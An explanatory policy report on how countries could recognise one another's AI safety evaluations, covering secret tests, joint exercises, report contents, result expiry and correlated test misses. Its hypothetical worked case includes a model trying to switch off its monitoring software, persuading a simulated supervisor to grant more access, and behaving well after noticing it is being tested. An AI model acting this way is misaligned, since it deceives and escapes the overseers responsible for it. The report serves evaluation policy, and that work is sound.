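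Canada's institute would share a test's methods but not its sensitive data. Thurnherr is more cautious about sharing detailed methods, because a technique that gets a model to reveal a dangerous ability could also help a criminal. The two positions are compatible if institutes describe how they ran a test without disclosing its contents. For example, an institute could report that it gave a model ten attempts and a set of laboratory planning tools, and that a human graded the answers, but withhold the prompt that produced a dangerous answer.

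Thurnherr also warns that if institutes all use the same methods to avoid duplicating work, they may all miss the same problem. Recognising another country's results carries this risk too, because every test a country decides not to repeat is one fewer chance to find a mistake.

### How to trust a secret test

If an institute reports that a model solved 140 of 200 secret biology tasks, a foreign authority cannot tell from the score whether the tasks were difficult, whether they resembled the work of making a weapon, or whether the graders made mistakes. The institute has good reasons to keep the tasks secret, but it is asking the authority to accept its word.

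One remedy is to let the authority send an observer with a security clearance to read the tasks and the model's answers at the institute, then report whether the work was sound without revealing its contents. Checking a random sample would save time and would probably reveal widespread faults, but it could easily miss rare ones. If 20 of the 200 tasks had a serious fault, an observer who examined 30 would have only about a 3 per cent chance of missing all the faulty ones. If only four tasks were faulty, the chance would be about 52 per cent.

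The observer could also watch the test. American officials did something similar when they watched European auditors assess drug regulators, and experts in the Common Criteria system follow some of a new member's evaluations from start to finish. An observer can confirm that the institute used the stated model, settings and number of attempts. Judging whether the tasks measure a real danger requires a specialist, such as a biologist who understands how someone might make a weapon.

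Two institutes could also compare their secret tests without showing them to each other. Each would run its own test on the same five downloadable models and publish the scores. If both tests ranked the models in roughly the same order, each institute would have some reason to trust the other's result on a sixth, unreleased model. However, the tests could agree because they shared a weakness, such as rewarding textbook knowledge of little use in a laboratory.

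Observers need clearances that both governments accept, and these are easiest to arrange between countries that already share intelligence. Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with New Zealand. The Network's other six members do not, though some may have separate arrangements for exchanging secrets. Even after a successful visit, the public would still have to take governments' word for the results, though from two governments instead of one.

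### Who ran the models in the joint exercises

An authority that has run similar tests itself can better judge a foreign test. Adan and colleagues examined how much of this experience each Network member gained from the three published joint exercises. For each member in each exercise, they recorded whether it led the work, designed new parts or ran models, and whether it used the models directly or worked on results from another institute. Three researchers coded every case separately, then settled disagreements by discussion.

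The table covers 22 of the 30 possible records for ten members across three exercises. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and the roles of seven members in the 2024 pilot are unknown because the report on it names only the three leaders.

| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UK | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
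| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Institutes that led an exercise or part of one also ran models in all eight cases. Members that did not lead ran models in five of their 14 recorded roles. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs. Because Canada is rich, Adan and colleagues conclude that national income alone does not explain the pattern.

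Kenya's part grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, it graded and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the test of AI agents. Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the grading guides. The judge models disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan team was therefore well placed to notice scoring errors, but it did not control the scoring system. The study does not attribute the errors to this division of work.

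These findings come from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. "None recorded" means that a report mentions no model runs, though some may have taken place. The reports also do not show whether Canada and Kenya lacked the means to run models or agreed to specialise in something else.

Developers' consent probably explains little of the pattern, because the first two exercises and the cyber part of the third used downloadable models. Computing power, staff and how members divided the work are more likely explanations. For unreleased models, a country without its own access would be at a greater disadvantage.

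Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to models and computing power, lead the work on at least one type of harm or task, and be allowed to publish separately and reuse the tools. Direct access conflicts with Thurnherr's advice to withhold unreleased models from the wider Network. This conflict doesn't apply to downloadable models, so the Network could let Kenya run its own fraud tasks on them without exposing any company's secrets.

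### Agreements between pairs of countries

Two governments can share more with each other than with the whole Network. In April 2024, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on testing advanced AI. They planned at least one joint test and considered exchanging staff. They did not announce any duty to accept each other's results, and the memorandum did not prevent the American request of September 2026.

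Britain and Canada renewed their own partnership on 13 October 2026, two days after The Telegraph reported the American reversal. Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- **Standards:** developing standards that work in both countries and choosing priorities for international ones.
- **Information:** sharing more about AI security, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports.
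- **Technical work:** regular exchanges on models' capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods, while "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The announcement does not commit either country to accept the other's findings, so it does not oblige Canada to act on a British test of a model. It mentions recognition once, as a purpose of "interoperable standards to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". Such standards could eventually help a British company show Canadian customers that it follows good security practices.

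If the staff exchanges happen, they may do more for trust than the standards. A Canadian specialist working in London could read tasks that the British institute would not send abroad, watch colleagues run them, and advise the Canadian government on how much to rely on the results.

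## Which parts of an AI evaluation could be recognised abroad

Existing agreements between governments mostly cover exchanging information. For example, Australia and Canada agreed to share information on AI risks, methods, tools and evaluations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia and Canada agree strengthen cooperation AI safety*. The areas of work listed there do not include acting on each other's results. Researchers, companies and officials have proposed going further, but they disagree about what one country should accept from another.

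### The proposals

The most ambitious proposals would put testing under a shared authority. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. An international network of institutes would oversee audits of these models and could pause their development. Countries would not have to recognise one another's verdicts, because they would all share a single one. But the earlier proposals the paper reviews start regulating at anywhere from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so even supporters of a treaty disagree about which models it should cover.

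*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) instead proposes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to harmonise and monitor national rules. Countries without rules certified by the agency could not import the most advanced chips. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission also called for compulsory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). That month, the White House asked American companies to keep new models from British testers, so it seems unlikely to let an international body make the final decision soon.

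Institutes could also specialise. CSIS suggests that each could take on work suited to its expertise, staff and budget, though in 2024 it thought it was too early to assign roles. One institute might do most of the cyber testing and another most of the multilingual testing. But if the cyber specialist lost access to a model, as the British institute did in September, its partners would have no cyber result for that model.

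Other proposals rely on private testers. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes combining companies' own tests, assessments by qualified third parties, and compulsory government tests before the most advanced models are released. If two countries accredited private testers against the same requirements, each could accept the other's testers, as countries already do with laboratories. Those requirements are still being developed. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

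Several proposals would have countries share measurements but make their own decisions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* (2025) suggests that the EU and Britain align how they measure risk thresholds, to allow "mutual risk measurement recognition". Qiao and colleagues would start with joint evaluations and test methods in controlled pilots before writing rules. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) calls for common measurements and for the United States to lead. Companies have an interest in taking fewer tests, and Microsoft funded the CSIS paper that warned about the cost of satisfying ten jurisdictions. The warning may still be right, but governments should estimate the savings themselves.

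Countries could also reuse safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates for writing them. A developer might claim that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, argue that a model which fails on a simulated network would also fail on a real one, and give its test results as evidence. Government bodies or accredited third parties would check the case, and agencies would share it through a registry. A foreign authority could then accept the evidence but reject the argument, for example because the simulated network had better defences than hospital networks in its own country.

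Finally, governments could recognise no part of a foreign evaluation for now, because the science is too immature. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot yet work as certification, and NIST wrote in January 2026 that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". These are good reasons to refuse a foreign certificate but weaker reasons to ignore foreign data, because an authority can read a doubtful result and give it little weight.

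### One model in two countries

Suppose country A's institute has tested a new model for CBRN risks, cyberattack and loss of control. Country B's law requires evidence on CBRN risks, cyberattack, manipulation and discrimination. The two countries are allies, and B's regulator wants to use as much of A's report as it can. For each harm, it checks whether A tested the same thing, whether the method is sound, whether it trusts the tester, and whether the threshold suits B.

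| Harm | Same harm? | Sound method? | Trusted tester? | Threshold | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Partly | Probably, but the tasks are secret | Yes, after a visit | B's own | Accepts the biology and chemistry data; adds nuclear and radiological tasks |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes, with full logs | Yes | B's own | Accepts the data; tests the public version |
| Manipulation | No | – | – | B's own | Runs its own test |
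| Discrimination | No | – | – | B's own | Runs its own test |
| Loss of control | Not required by B | Uncertain | Yes | None | Treats the result as a warning |

**CBRN.** A reports that the model solved 11 of 200 secret tasks, or 5.5 per cent, which is below B's limit of 15 per cent. The model solved 10 of the 180 biology and chemistry tasks, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 10 per cent. It solved only one of the 20 nuclear and radiological tasks, but with so few tasks the interval is about 1 to 24 per cent. B can accept the biology and chemistry result once one of its specialists has visited A and read a sample of the tasks. It needs results from more nuclear and radiological tasks to tell whether the model is below its limit there.

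In country A's cyberattack test, the model completed six of ten attacks on a simulated network with its safeguards off. Country B can check the logs for cheating and accept that result. But A did not test the public version, so B still has to find out how well the safeguards work, including in its own languages. A's government allowed the release because it was satisfied with the developer's safeguards. B could require stronger safeguards based on the same result.

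A tested manipulation as part of its work on loss of control, by measuring whether the model could persuade a simulated supervisor to give it more access. B's law is about models that mislead voters, so A's result does not meet the law's requirement. B has to run a study with its own citizens, although A's notes on which settings got the best performance from the model could save B some time.

**Discrimination.** B needs job applications with names that suggest the groups its own law protects. It also has to decide for itself which measure of fairness to use and how large a difference to allow.

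**Loss of control.** In three of 50 simulated jobs, the model tried to switch off the software monitoring it. B's law does not mention loss of control, so B's regulator may have no power to block the model for this behaviour. The regulator could still warn banks and power companies before they gave the model control of anything important.

Suppose a full test of each harm takes 20 staff-weeks, and the extra work on CBRN and cyberattack takes five each. B would then need 50 staff-weeks instead of 80. This is a useful saving, but much smaller than a reader might expect from the term "mutual recognition".

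### What a usable report contains

B could do none of this with only a list of scores. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that every report cover the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. For B's purposes, A's report would need at least these entries:

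| Item | What A's report might record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, the company that ran it, and the dates of the test |
| Safeguards | Off in every test, to measure the most the model could do |
| Tools and limits | A command line, no internet access, 5 million tokens per attempt |
| Elicitation | Six staff-weeks, with the settings that A tried and rejected |
| Test version | Version 2.1.0 of the simulated network; CBRN tasks never published |
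| Uncertainty | 95 per cent intervals and the formula used |
| Harms not tested | Manipulation, discrimination and privacy; few nuclear or radiological tasks |
| Interests | The developer gave access and saw a draft, but could not change the findings |
| Expiry | Ends if the model, its tools or its safeguards change, and after six months in any case |

The test version matters because institutes revise their tests. NAAIMES recommends numbering versions so that a move from 2.1.0 to 3.0.0 would mean a significant design change, and a move from 2.1.0 to 2.1.1 would mean only a bug fix. A bug fix can still change a score a lot, as happened with Singapore's maths score in the 2024 pilot by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. B should therefore ask what changed even when only the last number is different.

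The formula for uncertainty can also affect a decision. In Canada's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95 per cent interval of 74 to 89 per cent. The simpler formula used for the 40-out-of-100 example near the start gives 76 to 90 per cent. If B acted only when the whole interval was above 75 per cent, it would act on the second interval but not the first, although the model gave the same answers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that the usual ways of reporting benchmarks may rest on unstated assumptions or measure uncertainty inaccurately.

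NAAIMES also wants evaluators to report any signs that a model knew it was being tested. In the worked case, this would matter most for loss of control. If the model had written "this looks like a test" in 30 of the 47 jobs in which it behaved well, B should find those 30 jobs much less reassuring.

A would need to write more than one version of its report. Canada's institute suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as foreign governments, and for developers. The public version might describe how experts wrote and checked the CBRN tasks, while B's specialists could see some of the tasks. The institute also warns that an overly rigid template could encourage gaming. For example, a tester that had to report only the hours it spent on elicitation might spend many hours on settings unlikely to help.

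### When an update voids the result

Suppose A tests version 1.0 of a model in March and reports that the model cannot complete an attack on a simulated network. In May the developer releases version 1.1, which has had further training and can search the web. The report is still accurate about version 1.0, but people in B are now using a version that nobody has tested. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, points to this mismatch between annual certificates and models that now update weekly.

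A company that builds on another developer's model may not know about the change. Lee and colleagues note that developers can update their models without notice, so the company cannot freeze the version it tested. NAAIMES adds that a provider can make a model worse by running it with less precise numbers or the wrong settings. If A unknowingly tested such a copy, its report could be too reassuring from the start. NAAIMES therefore recommends comparing early results with the developer's own scores and investigating large differences.

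An evaluation result should expire as soon as the model gets new training, new tools or weaker safeguards. It should also have a final date, to cover changes outside the model, such as a new prompting technique that improves its performance. Qiao and colleagues similarly suggest recording a review date, reviewing major version updates, and testing again after a developer has fixed a problem.

Repeating the full evaluation after every small update would be too expensive, but a short check could show when it was necessary. Suppose version 1.0 solves 10 per cent of a large set of hacking tasks. A gives each new version 100 tasks from the set and repeats the full evaluation if that version solves 17 or more. If the true rate is still 10 per cent, this happens about 2 per cent of the time. If the rate has risen to 25 per cent, the check detects the rise about 98 per cent of the time. If it has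 risen to only 15 per cent, the check misses the rise about two times in three, so A would still need a final date.

A bad result usually stays valid longer than a good one. If version 1.0 can break into a company's network, version 1.1 probably can too, and B would be wise to assume so until a new test shows otherwise. The tested version of a downloadable model never changes, but users can retrain it or remove its safeguards. In the Paris Declaration, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, developers acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", a way of editing a model so that it stops refusing requests. B should therefore give little weight to a downloadable model's refusal rate and rely on tests run with the safeguards off.

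### Whether one test is enough

Recognition saves money by reducing the number of tests, but repeated tests can catch dangers that a single test misses. Suppose country A's test misses a dangerous capability 20 per cent of the time. If country B runs an equally good, independent test, both will miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. But if B copies A's tasks, prompts and grading rules, its test will tend to miss the same things.

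Let *m* be the chance that each test misses the danger, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent tests to 1 for tests that always miss together. The chance that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

| Correlation between the tests | Chance that both miss | Dangerous models missed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 6 |
| 0.9 (nearly the same method) | 18.4% | About 9 |
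| 1 (the same misses every time) | 20% | 10 |

A single test would miss ten of the 50, so adding an almost identical second test prevents only about one mistake. The 20 per cent figure is invented, and the correlation for real AI tests could be anywhere in this range. Two institutes could estimate the correlation by running both tests on models whose abilities they already knew.

Repeating a test is still useful for finding mistakes in how somebody ran it. The fault in the 2024 pilot was found because three institutes had given the same model the same maths problems. An authority should repeat the test if it suspects a software fault, and use a different test if it doubts the method.

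Checking a result with a different method costs much more than rerunning the same test. The British institute's twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network cost about $2,000 in total, estimated from the median cost of a run. A second country could rerun the same attacks cheaply, but it would have to pay specialists to build another network if it wanted a substantially independent result.

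Each extra test helps less than the one before, even when the tests are independent. If one test has a 20 per cent chance of missing the danger, a second reduces that to 4 per cent and a third to 0.8 per cent. False alarms also add up. If each test wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless models, and any flag is enough to stop a release, ten independent tests would stop about 40 per cent of harmless models. CSIS is therefore right that ten separate national tests would be wasteful, but that doesn't mean one is enough. For the most serious harms, two or three institutes could deliberately use different methods, and other countries could use all their results.

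### Choosing the easiest tester

Once several countries recognise one another's testers, a developer can look for the most lenient. Suppose five honest testers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of missing a certain danger. A developer that quietly tried all five and published only the best report would have a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>) of getting a report that missed the danger.

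Canada's institute recommends disclosing conflicts of interest. This would tell B about a tester's links to the developer but would not reveal the four reports the developer withheld. A public register would reveal them if every developer had to enter each outside test before it began. NAAIMES already describes preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their experiments and approve a draft report before they start work on the model. Regulators could also assign testers, so that developers could not choose their own.

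Developers could still use private testing to find out which faults a recognised tester was likely to notice. This would have some benefit, because some developers would then fix the faults. Recognised testers could keep some tasks secret and change them regularly to make it harder to prepare only for the test. Microsoft's proposed compulsory government tests would give developers less choice in the testing of the most advanced models, but if only one government ran them, other countries would depend on how strict that government was.

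### Local harms and the richest institutes

A shared list of harms could draw attention away from local ones. The Paris Declaration's framework emphasises cyberattack, CBRN and loss of control, so a small institute that wanted foreign recognition might put most of its staff on those. Automated testing could add to the problem. NAAIMES warns that it can favour abilities that are easy to score by machine, so testers might neglect insults that only local people recognise.

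Recognition could also help local testing. In the worked case, B saved 30 staff-weeks, enough to test another local harm thoroughly, though its government might cut the budget instead. Countries could at least agree that the shared list is a minimum and that every report must name the harms it leaves out. B's regulator would then be less likely to mistake a good report on cyberattack for evidence that the model was safe in general.

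Richer institutes would also have more influence over shared methods. In 2024 CSIS put the typical institute's budget at around $10 million a year and the British institute's at about $65 million. It recommended giving members who contributed more a greater say in the Network. The richer members have supplied much of the software. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that the Network's pilot used Inspect and Moonshot, which two of its members had developed. Institutes that use the same software are more likely to share its faults.

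CSIS's proposal makes sense for technical work. An institute that has run hundreds of cyber tests probably knows more about token limits than one that has run none, and free software saves smaller institutes from building their own. The proposal makes less sense for choosing which harms to test or how much risk to accept, because having more money does not help one country understand another's priorities. Qiao and colleagues want international support to produce tools that countries can use and maintain locally. Staff who can use and maintain those tools could also check a foreign report, whereas a government without such staff would have little choice but to accept the tester's conclusions along with its data.
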